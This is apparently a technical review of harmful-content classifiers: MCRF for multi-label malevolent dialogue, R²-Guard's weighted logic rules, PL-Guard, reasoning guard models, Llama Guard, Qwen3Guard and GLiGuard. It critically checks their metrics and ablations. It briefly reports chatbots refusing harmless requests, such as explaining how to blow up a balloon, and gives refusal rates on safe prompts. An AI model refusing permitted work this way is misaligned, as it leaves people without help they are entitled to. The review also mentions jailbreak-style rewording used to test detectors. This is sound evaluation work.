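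*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) describes image classifiers that performed nearly as well as those trained on fully labelled data, with roughly a tenth as many labels. The malevolent dialogue data are easier in one respect, because the label "non-malevolent" rules out all the others. The harmless utterances, which are the majority, therefore already have complete labels.

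### How a conditional random field works

The "CRF" in the name stands for conditional random field, a model that labels a whole sequence at once. It gives every possible sequence of labels a score with two parts. Emission scores measure how well each label fits the text of its utterance, and transition scores measure how well each label follows the one before it. For utterances x and a sequence of labels y:

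score(y) = Σᵢ emission(yᵢ, x) + Σᵢ transition(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ)

P(y | x) = exp(score(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(score) over all possible sequences, so the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax function applied to sequences instead of single labels.

Suppose one person writes "It's your fault" and another answers "Fine, have it your way." The first utterance has an emission score of 2.0 for blame and 0 for harmless. The second has 0.8 for anger and 1.0 for harmless. The transition score is 0.5 when anger follows blame or harmless follows harmless, and 0 otherwise.

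| First utterance | Second utterance | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Anger | 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.3 | 0.50 |
| Blame | Harmless | 2.0 + 1.0 + 0 = 3.0 | 0.37 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | Anger | 0 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.04 |

The answer is slightly more likely to be harmless than angry based on its text alone, but the accusation before it changes the decision to anger.

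A CRF adds few parameters to a large encoder. The BERT-CRF baseline has only 360 more than BERT, which has about 109 million. That difference matches an 18 × 18 table of transition scores between labels, plus one score per label for starting a dialogue and one for ending it.

### Reading the dialogue and the label names together

MCRF uses BERT as its encoder. The input is a whole dialogue followed by the names of the 18 labels, up to 512 tokens in total. A marker in front of each utterance collects its representation, and alternating codes mark where one utterance ends and the next begins. The encoder produces one list of numbers for each utterance and one for each label name.

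BERT updates every token using all the others, so an utterance's representation can also depend on the label names and on later turns of the dialogue. A filter that checks a reply before the user sees it has no later turns to read. MCRF may therefore score somewhat lower when used this way.

BERT also takes a code for each token's position, normally its place in the text. For the label names, Zhang and colleagues replaced this with the label's position in the taxonomy tree, given by the path from the root to the label. Blame, for example, has the position (1, 2, 0), where the numbers stand for its top-level class, its broader group (insult) and its place within that group. Arrogance is in the same group, so its position differs only in the last number. This was meant to help BERT represent related labels in related ways.

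For labels in different groups, the tree shows only that both are malevolent. This applies to the team's main example of labels that occur together, disgust (in "hate") and negative intergroup attitude (in "stereotype"), and to the pair in their case study, violence and self-hurt.

### A matrix of similar labels

To relate labels across groups, MCRF has a matrix V with an entry for every pair of labels. Each entry is the average of two similarities:

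V(a, b) = ½ × [cos(rₐ, r_b) + cos(cₐ, c_b)]

Here rₐ is BERT's representation of the name of label a, and cₐ is a list of phrase counts from the utterances with that label. The team tried phrases of one to four words and chose two-word phrases. The cosine similarity, cos, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the vector lengths of both lists. Two labels that share no phrases have a phrase similarity of 0, and a label's similarity to itself is 1.

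V therefore measures similarity, not co-occurrence. Anger and disgust might share phrases such as "I hate" because many utterances express both, or because workers can't tell the two apart and choose one or the other.

The matrix also covers the label "non-malevolent". Harmless and harmful utterances share many ordinary word pairs, such as "you are", and the published equations do not treat this label differently. V may therefore link threats to "non-malevolent" as well as to other harms.

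### Softening the training target

MCRF uses V to change what the model learns from each training utterance. The original target, y, is a list with 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the other 17. The softened target is:

ỹ = λVy + y

Multiplying V by y gives the recorded label's similarities to all the labels. The setting λ determines how much of these similarities to add, and Zhang and colleagues chose a value of 1.

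In the case study, the utterance about a head smashed into a brick building has the labels violence and self-hurt, for which V is 0.1923. If a similar training utterance had only the label "violence", the softened values would be:

- violence: 1 × 1 + 1 = 2
- self-hurt: 1 × 0.1923 + 0 = 0.1923

The loss function needs probabilities that add up to 1, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they convert these values. The obvious way is to divide each value by the total. The result then depends on how similar the other 16 labels are to violence, which the case study doesn't report. The first column of results below assumes that these 16 similarities are all 0, and the second assumes that they are all 0.1923.

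| λ | Violence / self-hurt, other similarities 0 | Violence / self-hurt, other similarities 0.1923 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| ½ | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.48 / 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.91 / 0.09 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.89 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.04 |

In the second case, softening moves most of the target to 16 labels that don't apply. Even in the first case, self-hurt gets only a tenth as much of the target as violence does, although both labels are correct.

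A distribution like this is an awkward target for a multi-label detector. The loss comes from *Phrase Grounding by Soft-Label Chain Conditional Random Field* (2019), which is about matching phrases to parts of an image when more than one match is correct. In that paper, each number is the chance of drawing that label when picking one correct label at random, so an utterance with two correct labels should have a target of 0.5 for each. The paper warns against reading the numbers as confidence that each label is right.

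It is also unclear how MCRF turns its probabilities into a set of labels. An ordinary CRF assigns one label per utterance, but MCRF assigned both correct labels in the case study. Zhang and colleagues don't state a threshold or any other rule for adding a second label.

### The two transition tables and the loss

MCRF has a second transition table because the same history can affect two speakers differently, as when blame leads to more blame from one and anger from the other. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the score simplifies to:

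score(y) = Σᵢ emission(yᵢ, x) + ½ × Σᵢ [T(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ) + T′(yᵢ₋₂, yᵢ)]

When two people take turns, the previous utterance is the other speaker's, and the one before that is the same speaker's. T covers the link to the previous utterance, and T′ covers the link to the one before it. MCRF has 324 (18 × 18) more adjustable numbers than BERT-CRF, all in the extra table, so the tree positions and the matrix V add none.

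The second example in the case study shows how much a transition can affect the predicted label. Someone jokes about wanting an invitation so they can get drunk and be inappropriate. Both baselines labelled this "immoral and illegal", while MCRF correctly labelled it non-malevolent. Zhang and colleagues point to the speaker's first utterance, which was also non-malevolent. After a non-malevolent utterance, the transition score is 0.2725 for another non-malevolent one and −0.1183 for an "immoral and illegal" one.

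The difference is 0.39, which the formula halves to about 0.2. Emission scores in the published formula run from 0 to 1, so 0.2 is enough to reverse a fairly close decision but not a clear one. It multiplies the odds in favour of the harmless label by exp(0.195), or about 1.2.

Training compares the model's probabilities p with the softened target q using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

loss = Σ_y q(y | x) × log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

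The sum runs over all label sequences, and the loss is 0 when the model matches the target. For one utterance with a target of 0.91 for violence and 0.09 for self-hurt, a model that predicts 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of about 0.12. With the original target, the same prediction would have a loss of 0.01. Softening therefore trains the model to keep some probability for self-hurt.

The team first fine-tuned BERT alone for two epochs, or passes through the training data. They then trained BERT and the CRF together for another ten, with much smaller steps for BERT.

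### The gain over two baselines

The table gives the test results in per cent. BERT is the ordinary softmax classifier, and BERT-CRF adds a CRF with one transition table.

| Measure (macro) | BERT | BERT-CRF | MCRF | Gain over BERT-CRF, in points | Announced gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67.73 | 69.62 | 82.99 | 13.37 | 16.1% |
| Recall | 33.59 | 33.57 | 38.12 | 4.55 | 11.9% |
| F1 | 42.32 | 43.30 | 49.20 | 5.90 | 12.0% |
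| Jaccard | 37.25 | 40.83 | 43.46 | 2.63 | 6.1% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the reported gains by dividing the difference in scores by MCRF's score. For F1, this is 5.90 / 49.20, or 12.0%. The usual method divides by the baseline score, which would give 13.6%, so their percentages slightly understate the improvement. On the validation set, MCRF's F1 was 50.58 and BERT-CRF's was 44.81, a similar gap.

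A gain of almost 6 points is large compared with the 1 point that BERT-CRF gained over BERT. But the team compared MCRF with only two baselines, neither of which addresses the missing labels. They did not compare it with an encoder with a sigmoid output for each label, or with any existing method for learning from single positive labels. They also report no repeated training runs or significance tests, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

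### How many labels could one guess per utterance find?

Of the 1,397 malevolent test utterances, 733 have one label, 574 have two, 85 have three and 5 have four:

733 × 1 + 574 × 2 + 85 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 2,156 labels

A detector that gave every malevolent utterance one correct label would find 1,397 of the harm labels, or 65%. To find more, it would have to assign more than one label to some utterances. The 65% ceiling applies to recall over all harm labels together. Macro recall, which gives each category equal weight, could exceed it.

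The ceiling helps to explain BERT's results. On the single-label test described earlier, BERT's macro recall with 18 classes was 53.22%, compared with 33.59% here. Multiplying 53.22% by 0.65 gives 34.6%, so the extra labels alone could account for almost the whole drop. They could also explain why precision rose from 59.31% to 67.73%. If an utterance is both angry and disgusted, either guess now counts as right. The comparison is only approximate because different workers labelled the two test sets.

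All three models are far below the ceiling, so they must have other problems besides missing second labels. For any category, the number of labels a detector assigns is the number of true labels multiplied by recall and divided by precision. MCRF's average recall and precision give 2,156 × 0.3812 / 0.8299, or about 990 harm labels for 1,397 malevolent utterances. The estimate is rough because the averages weight rare and common categories equally. Still, it suggests that MCRF left many malevolent utterances with no harm label, which is a worse failure in a safety filter than missing a second label.

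Performance was worst on utterances with several labels. The table gives Jaccard scores in per cent.

| Labels on the utterance | BERT | BERT-CRF | MCRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.16 | 44.02 | 46.39 |
| 2 | 11.84 | 13.06 | 15.23 |
| 3 | 11.48 | 11.89 | 12.88 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 11.33 | 10.00 |

MCRF improved on BERT-CRF by 2.4 points for utterances with one label and 2.2 points for those with two. If it had learned to find second labels, it should have gained more on the two-label utterances. Its relative gain was larger there, at 17% compared with 5%, but from a very low base. The four-label row covers only five utterances, and Zhang and colleagues note that its scores changed dramatically between epochs.

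The team probably calculated a Jaccard score for each category and averaged those, since they describe their results as macro scores. These can't be averages over individual utterances, as in the worked example at the start of the report, because a program that called every test utterance non-malevolent would then score 75% overall. If the scores are averaged by category, the drop from 46.39 to 15.23 may partly reflect which categories appear in each group. Harmless utterances also have one label, and if the first row includes them, they make that group easier.

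Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators could use the number of labels on an utterance to judge how malevolent it is. But MCRF scores so low on utterances with several labels that its label count would be a poor guide to severity.

### Which part produced the gain?

The team ran an ablation study, removing MCRF's components one at a time. The last column shows the loss in F1 compared with the complete model.

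| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MCRF | 82.99 | 38.19 | 49.20 | – |
| Without the same-speaker table T′ | 84.37 | 37.08 | 48.58 | 0.62 |
| Without softened targets | 83.60 | 36.78 | 47.96 | 1.24 |
| Without tree positions | 69.34 | 33.79 | 43.27 | 5.93 |
| Without softened targets or tree positions | 69.87 | 33.16 | 42.62 | 6.58 |
| BERT-CRF, for comparison | 69.62 | 33.57 | 43.30 | 5.90 |

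(The main results give the complete model's recall as 38.12 instead of 38.19.)

Without the tree positions, MCRF still has its softened targets and both transition tables, but its F1 is 43.27, practically the same as BERT-CRF's 43.30. So softening the targets and adding the second table bring no measurable gain without the tree positions. When the positions are included, softening adds 1.24 points and the second table adds 0.62, but without repeated runs, gains this small could be chance.

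Zhang and colleagues conclude that relations in the taxonomy and relations between turns both help. The results support the narrower claim that changing the position codes helped a great deal in this experiment. It is harder to explain why, because the codes apply to the label names, while the classifier bases its decision on the representations of the utterances. The tree also contains little information about how labels such as violence and self-hurt are related. Finally, most of the gain was in precision, whereas missing labels should mainly reduce recall.

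The training procedure makes the size of the effect even more surprising. According to the instructions Zhang and colleagues published with their code, MCRF starts from the fine-tuned BERT that also serves as a baseline. BERT's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is then 40 times smaller than in the first fine-tuning. The encoder therefore has ten epochs to learn to use the new position codes, but only through very small changes.

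The ablation may also remove more than the tree. According to the instructions, users run it by deleting the setting that passes position codes to BERT. In standard BERT software, this setting covers the whole input. If MCRF also numbers the words of the utterances in its own way, deleting the setting would change their positions too.

A better control, which Zhang and colleagues do not report, would keep the position codes but assign the labels to random places in the tree. If a random tree worked as well as the real one, the gain would not come from how the harms are related.

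They tested four values of λ, which sets the strength of the softening. F1 was 47.96 with λ = 0, 48.50 with ½, 49.20 with 1 and 49.10 with 2. They think too large a value pulls the target away from the recorded label, but the 0.1-point difference in F1 between λ = 1 and λ = 2 is too small to show this.

### Whose previous turn matters more?

F1 was 48.58 with only the table T and 47.10 with only T′. This could show whether a speaker's own history or the other person's last message is more informative, but Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about which table is which. In their equations, T links an utterance to the other speaker's previous turn and T′ links it to the same speaker's, but their discussion of the results reverses the two. Zhang repeats the contradiction in the thesis version.

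The equations are more likely to be right. They are consistent with the note on the ablation study, according to which BERT-CRF already captures the relation between different speakers. An ordinary CRF links each label to the one just before it, which is the other speaker's when two people take turns. If the equations are right, the other person's last message helps about 1.5 points more than the speaker's own.

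### Harm without telltale words

Zhang and colleagues report that MCRF fails on deceit because speakers express it implicitly. They don't publish scores for individual categories, so the size of the problem is unknown. The design offers little help because a successful lie looks like an ordinary statement, so counting word pairs from examples of deceit would mostly pick up ordinary language.

The failure also occurs with disgust, not just deceit. *MPHDetect* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one person says they volunteer at an animal shelter and the other calls them an "overly cheerful" do-gooder. The correct label is disgust, but MCRF labelled the answer non-malevolent.

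### A later test by another group

Xu and colleagues also retrained MCRF and compared it with their own model, which uses GPT-3.5 to describe the emotions, topics and speakers in a dialogue. They compared the models on the original single-label Twitter dialogues and on Chinese counselling dialogues with eight labels, such as "toxic language" and "nonfactual statement". The table gives macro F1 in per cent.

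| Model | Twitter dialogues | Counselling dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, without training examples | 24.86 | 21.15 |
| BERT | 53.00 | 45.51 |
| BERT-CRF | 53.96 | 46.39 |
| MCRF | 54.99 | 47.22 |
| MPHDetect | 56.71 | 48.20 |

MCRF was still the best of the older models on both datasets, but its lead over BERT-CRF was only about 1 point, compared with almost 6 in the original experiment. GPT-3.5's low score is weak evidence of how the much stronger language models of 2026 would perform.

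The group's second paper, *Modeling Implicit Emotion and User-specific Context for Malevolence Detection* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), has the same scores as the first for BERT, BERT-CRF and MCRF, so it doesn't count as another independent test. It adds that the team fine-tuned these models under the same experimental settings and that the Twitter test set has 5,673 utterances, as many as the multi-label test set.

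Even the 1-point lead on the Twitter data is doubtful. A macro F1 can't be higher than the F1 calculated from macro precision and macro recall. With MCRF's precision of 53.65% and recall of 56.02%, the limit is 54.81, but the published score is 54.99. The published scores for BERT and BERT-CRF equal their limits, which suggests that the team calculated them from the averages instead of averaging the categories' F1 scores. In that case, the true macro F1 of both baselines could be lower, and MCRF's lead could be larger or smaller than published. All three scores are also below the 55.57 that BERT reached in the 2021 experiments on the same dataset.

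A smaller lead doesn't necessarily contradict the original result, because the later test counts only one label per utterance. If MCRF correctly adds a second label to a violent utterance, its score doesn't improve. The original single-label data therefore can't show whether MCRF finds the labels that were missing from its training set. Another team could check this on the multi-label test set, using several training runs and a randomly arranged taxonomy for comparison.

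## Can written rules linking harm categories improve detection?

MCRF infers label relations from word counts and a taxonomy tree, but developers already know some of these relations. For example, they know that instructions for self-harm are a kind of self-harm content. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) encodes such knowledge as logical rules and uses them to combine the scores of existing detectors. The system can screen both prompts and replies, and it outputs a single probability that a text is unsafe.

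### From category scores to a verdict

Existing detectors, such as OpenAI's and LlamaGuard, give R²-Guard a probability for each harm category. It also starts with a probability that the text is unsafe overall. Developers then supply two kinds of rules, each with a weight:

- Direct rules link a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe".
- Indirect rules link categories to each other, as in "self-harm instructions implies self-harm".

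A Markov logic network, a statistical model built from weighted rules, gives every possible combination of labels a score:

score = (product of the label probabilities) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold)

For a label absent from the combination, the product uses 1 minus its probability. The probability of "unsafe" is the total score of the combinations that include it, divided by the total score of all combinations.

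Suppose the detectors give 0.8 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe" with a weight of 1. The rule fails only when a text is labeled self-harm but not unsafe. It holds for the other three label combinations, which multiplies each of their scores by exp(1), or about 2.718.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Does the rule hold? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
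| No | No | 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.104 | Yes | 0.283 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.096 | Yes | 0.261 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416 | No | 0.416 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384 | Yes | 1.044 |

The two unsafe combinations have a total of 1.305 out of 2.003, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.48 to 0.65.

### Why the verdict can only go up

If the self-harm score is 0.1 instead of 0.8, the probability of "unsafe" still rises slightly, to about 0.50. The rule says nothing about texts without self-harm, so a low self-harm score gives it no reason to lower the verdict. A direct rule with weight w, for a category with probability s, multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by:

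1 / [1 − s × (1 − exp(−w))]

This is never less than 1 if the weight is positive. Of the 52 rules listed in the conference version, Kang and Li (2025), the 35 direct rules all conclude that a text is unsafe, and the 17 indirect rules don't mention the verdict. With positive weights, R²-Guard's final probability therefore can't be lower than its starting probability.

This makes false alarms a concern. In one of Kang and Li's experiments, the learned weights averaged 5.57. At that weight, a self-harm score of 0.1 would raise the 0.48 in the example to 0.51, just over the usual threshold of 0.5. Small increases also add up. If all 35 categories scored 0.1 and only the direct rules applied, a starting probability of 0.05 would become 0.67.

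Several of the 35 categories also cover the same harm, because they come from four detectors. Three detectors have a general self-harm category, but no rule links the three, so the network counts them as separate evidence. If an ambiguous text scored 0.5 in all three, their direct rules would raise a starting probability from 0.20 to 0.66.

### What the indirect rules do

An indirect rule can correct one category's score using another's. Suppose the detectors give 0.7 for self-harm instructions but only 0.4 for self-harm, which makes little sense if self-harm instructions are a kind of self-harm. An indirect rule linking the two with a weight of 1 raises the self-harm score to 0.54 and lowers the self-harm instructions score to 0.59. Adding the direct rule from self-harm to "unsafe" raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.58, compared with 0.55 without the indirect rule.

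Some of the indirect rules follow from the definitions, such as the rule that sexual content about minors is also sexual content. Others are rough generalisations. For example, the rule that profanity implies an insult is wrong for "That was a damn good film", and the rule that criminal planning implies violence is wrong for tax fraud.

In two rules, one label excludes another. Under one of these rules, a text that expresses an intention to self-harm does not contain self-harm instructions, but a single message could easily do both. The network can override a rule when the detectors' scores are high enough, so a bad rule distorts the result but does not completely determine it.

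Written rules are at least easy to inspect and change. Kang and Li added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence to R²-Guard one at a time, each with its own detector and rules, and R²-Guard handled the new categories without retraining.

### Scoring fewer combinations

With 35 categories and "unsafe", there are 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. To reduce this number, Kang and Li draw a graph in which rules connect categories, and use a clustering algorithm to divide it into groups. The network then processes each group in turn together with "unsafe", and carries the updated probability of "unsafe" to the next group. Seven groups of five categories, for example, would need only 7 × 2⁶ = 448 combinations. The result is exact if no rule connects categories in different groups.

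In the preprint, which used fewer detectors, clustering cut the time for this step from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text without changing average performance. Running the detectors takes far longer, so the rules add less than 1% to the total time.

### How much do the rules add?

The fairest test compares R²-Guard, which uses rules, with a simple system that takes the highest score from the same category detectors. Kang and Li measure both by the area under the precision-recall curve. In the preprint, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 over six datasets and the simple system averaged 0.816. The conference version added two sources of category scores to both systems, and the averages rose to 0.882 and 0.833.

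| Dataset | Highest score | Direct rules only | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.863 | 0.898 | 0.927 |
| ToxicChat | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.910 |
| XSTest | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.916 |
| Overkill | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
| BeaverTails | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| TwinSafety | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.780 |
| Average | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.882 |

R²-Guard does better on every dataset, but almost half of the total gain comes from TwinSafety, which Kang and Li built themselves from pairs of similar safe and unsafe texts. On the other five datasets, the average gain is 0.031.

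Taking the maximum is also a weak baseline on TwinSafety. It scores 0.642, although two of the detectors it draws on score 0.737 and 0.773 alone. R²-Guard scores 0.780, only 0.007 more than the stronger of these. Kang and Li don't report a comparison with a small classifier trained on the same category scores, so it is unclear whether the improvement requires logical rules or just a better way to combine scores.

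The direct rules add only 0.008 to the average, which suggests that the relations between categories produce most of the gain. However, the published score for indirect rules alone on the OpenAI dataset, 0.275, doesn't fit the formula. Without direct rules, nothing connects the categories to the verdict, so the network should return its starting probability unchanged. It should do the same when every weight is zero, and that setting scored 0.854 on the same dataset. The experiment must have changed something besides the rules, which makes it harder to tell how much each kind of rule contributes.

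### Do the weights matter?

R²-Guard can learn its weights from labelled texts or from simulated category scores. The simulation labels an example unsafe if any category score is above 0.5, which is the same as applying that threshold to the highest score. Kang and Li first reported that the two methods performed equally well, but in the conference version, labelled texts worked better.

Rule weights learned from BeaverTails had a correlation of 0.801 with the correlations between harm categories. This suggests that the weights reflect real relations, though the analysis covered only five categories. The exact weights seem to matter little for performance. On the OpenAI dataset, the score was 0.931 when every rule had a weight of 10, 0.928 when every rule had a weight of 1,000, and 0.927 with weights learned by simulation.

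### A robustness test without harmless prompts

Kang and Li also tested harmful prompts with extra text or new wording meant to get them past a detector. R²-Guard flagged 98.6% of them on average, compared with 74.7% for the maximum. It flagged only 58% and 37% of the prompts in two further sets, which language models had reworded, though Kang and Li point out that some of the rewording made the prompts less harmful.

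Every original prompt in this test was unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure false alarms. The six datasets do include harmless texts, but the precision-recall area depends only on how a detector ranks texts, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones would score above 0.5, the threshold in the robustness test.

### Later systems with written rules

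*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies weighted rules to AI agents, which take actions such as buying a product or deleting data. A language model extracts the rules from policy documents, and a Markov logic network checks each action against the relevant ones. The team warns that a fixed threshold on the network's probability can cause many false alarms, so ShieldAgent instead compares the probability with and without the action. It found 90.1% of rule violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases.

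*PL-Guard* (2026), by Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, is more relevant to chatbot replies. It is unrelated to the Polish benchmark of the same name. Its rules combine a fact about the prompt with a fact about the reply, such as "the user asks for help with a cyberattack" and "the reply gives steps". A language model estimates the probability of each fact, and a logic program multiplies them. Other rules detect needless refusals, so the system can also recommend a more helpful answer. In one example, a chatbot had refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The system multiplied the probability of a refusal (0.867) by that of a harmless context (0.621) to get a probability of 0.54 that the refusal was needless.

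Many weak rules can add up to a high score in a detailed policy, so PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule instead of the combined score. The table shows results on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Another language model judged the final replies.

| System | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Refusals on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
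| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful replies but caused 23 more refusals of safe requests. Making the rules more detailed by going from 4 facts to 16 reduced harmful help from 2.0% to 0.5%, but going to 24 brought no further improvement.

Rules can't correct a detector that misses the relevant fact. When a user asked how to get someone else's official record, the language model gave only a 6% probability that the request was harmful, so the logic program calculated almost no risk and left the reply unchanged. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding facts about third-party records and authorisation, although they concede that a reply pointing to the proper government office is arguably safe.

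### Guard models that reason before they answer

Many guard models from 2025 and 2026 write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and contain no explicit rules. Zheng et al. (2025) report in *RSafe* that one such model matched leading guards on prompts and replies and did better on new harm categories. But comparisons between different guards don't show whether the reasoning is responsible for these results, since the models usually differ in other ways too.

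In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same base models on the same data with and without written reasoning. With a Llama model, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With a smaller T5 model, reasoning lowered the average from 80.02 to 72.97. When Na had a reasoning guard generate its reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of inputs, so the verdict was mostly settled before the reasoning began.

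Reasoning can also make false alarms harder to control. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning improved accuracy overall. But when the threshold was set so that a fine-tuned guard flagged at most 1% of safe texts, the guard caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when the answer was wrong. For one safe text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Averaging the scores from both modes helped detect unsupported answers, but the paper doesn't report results for averaging on harmful content.

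Writing out the reasoning is also slow, so some newer guards reason internally. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) gradually replaces written explanations with internal states during training, and *RealGuard* (2026) adds explanations on request.

 Both classify replies as well as prompts.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard that generates arguments for a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before choosing between them. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a second guard to imitate it without writing out the arguments. The second guard was 19.4 times faster on single prompts, with similar F1 scores (88.9 and 89.1 on one dataset). It can produce a written explanation afterwards, but this text doesn't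 affect the verdict, so an operator shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of how the guard decided.

Na expects reasoning to be more useful for policies that take several steps to apply or combine several rules, which the standard tests rarely include. *AdaGuard* (2026) is closer to this situation because it checks a prompt against a list of written policies and decides for each one whether to reason first. Its test policies came from the same synthetic process as its training policies, so it still needs testing on policies that operators use.

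## How do current safety classifiers label several harms at once?

Guard models in the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families write the names of the harm categories they detect, while GLiGuard, released in May 2026, computes a separate score for each category. Both designs can give a reply several labels, but Llama Guard hardly ever lists more than one. Few tests check whether a second or third label is right.

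### Writing a verdict and a list

Llama Guard is a line of language models that Meta trained to judge prompts and replies. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the input contains a list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If it writes "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a second line, separated by commas.

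Llama Guard 4, the latest version, has 12 billion parameters and reads images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. The menu on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page shows no later version. NVIDIA also offers its own guard, which lists violated categories from a set of 23. Some newer guards, such as Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read a policy that the operator writes into the prompt, so the operator can change the categories without retraining the model.

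A classifier that writes out a list of harms gives only one score with it. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which describes an earlier version, defines this score as the probability that the first token is "unsafe". An operator can use it to make the whole verdict stricter, but not to be stricter about self-harm than about violence. The probabilities of the category names are a poor substitute for separate scores. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary Llama 3 models put nearly all the probability on one label at a time.

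Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses this label for replies that are not openly harmful but that could cause harm in some settings or offend some readers. The operator chooses whether to treat such replies as harmful. Ovalle and colleagues tested both choices on the benchmark they built for their own guard, Iris.

| Measure | "Controversial" counts as harmful | "Controversial" counts as safe |
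|---|---|---|
| F1 on replies | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Safe replies flagged | 6.4% | 1.7% |
| F1 on prompts | 78.4% | 64.0% |
| Safe prompts flagged | 29.3% | 5.9% |

The extra verdict therefore works like a threshold with two settings. The classifier gives one verdict for the whole message, even when a reply combines a borderline joke with instructions for a cyberattack.

### How often does the list contain two categories?

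da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts as training data for smaller classifiers. They then grouped its categories into seven. In the larger part of the data, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe prompts had two categories. In the rest, none did.

The grouping may have hidden some pairs, since it merged hate and defamation, for example, into one category. Prompts may also combine harms less often than replies do, because many contain only one request. Even so, 0.05% is very low. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, also fits this pattern, describing the output of Llama Guard 4 as a verdict and a single harm category.

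Results from the smaller classifiers suggest that output format affects how often a classifier assigns several categories. A language model that wrote its verdict as text never gave two categories to any of the 6,361 test prompts. Other classifiers learned from the same labels but had a sigmoid output for each category, and 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts contained two or three categories.

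Some of these extra labels may be false alarms, because da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave rare categories more weight in training, which tends to raise those categories' scores. The test set has only one category per prompt, so a correct second label gets no credit.

### Scoring every label in one pass

GLiGuard is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, based on a relative of BERT. In one pass, it can judge whether a prompt or reply is safe, whether a reply is a refusal, which of 14 harm categories apply, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies a prompt uses. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Zaratiana and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

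1. The input starts with the name of each task and its possible labels. A marker precedes each label, and the text to be judged comes last.
2. The encoder updates every token using all the others. The marker for "violence" therefore collects information from the text and from the names of the other labels.
3. A small network, the same one for every label, turns the final representation of each marker into a raw score.
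4. For tasks with one answer, such as safe or unsafe, softmax picks a label. For harm categories and jailbreak strategies, each label gets its own sigmoid, with a threshold of 0.5.

MCRF also took label names as input, but it classified the utterance representations. GLiGuard classifies the label representations, which the encoder recomputes for each text.

An operator can drop a category by leaving its name out of the input. This could change the scores of the remaining labels, because the encoder processes them together. To make GLiGuard less sensitive to changes in the label list, the team shuffled the labels throughout training and left each one out 15% of the time.

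Relations between labels can affect the scores through the encoder, but the output can't represent how two labels depend on each other once the text is known. In the earlier example, "Well, that was clever" had a 30% chance of blame and a 30% chance of demeaning language, but no chance of both. Separate sigmoids can give each label a score of 0.3, but treating the labels as independent would then imply a 9% chance of both.

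### Several outputs, one recorded label

The training loss for the harm categories is also separate for each label. With a raw score s and a recorded value y, which is 1 if the label applies and 0 if not, it is:

loss = −Σ [y × log sigmoid(s) + (1 − y) × log(1 − sigmoid(s))]

The sum runs over all the labels, which would suit training texts with complete sets of labels, but each of GLiGuard's training texts has at most one harm category. Zaratiana and colleagues took human labels for safety and refusals from an existing dataset, then asked GPT-4.1 to assign one of the 14 harm categories to each unsafe text.

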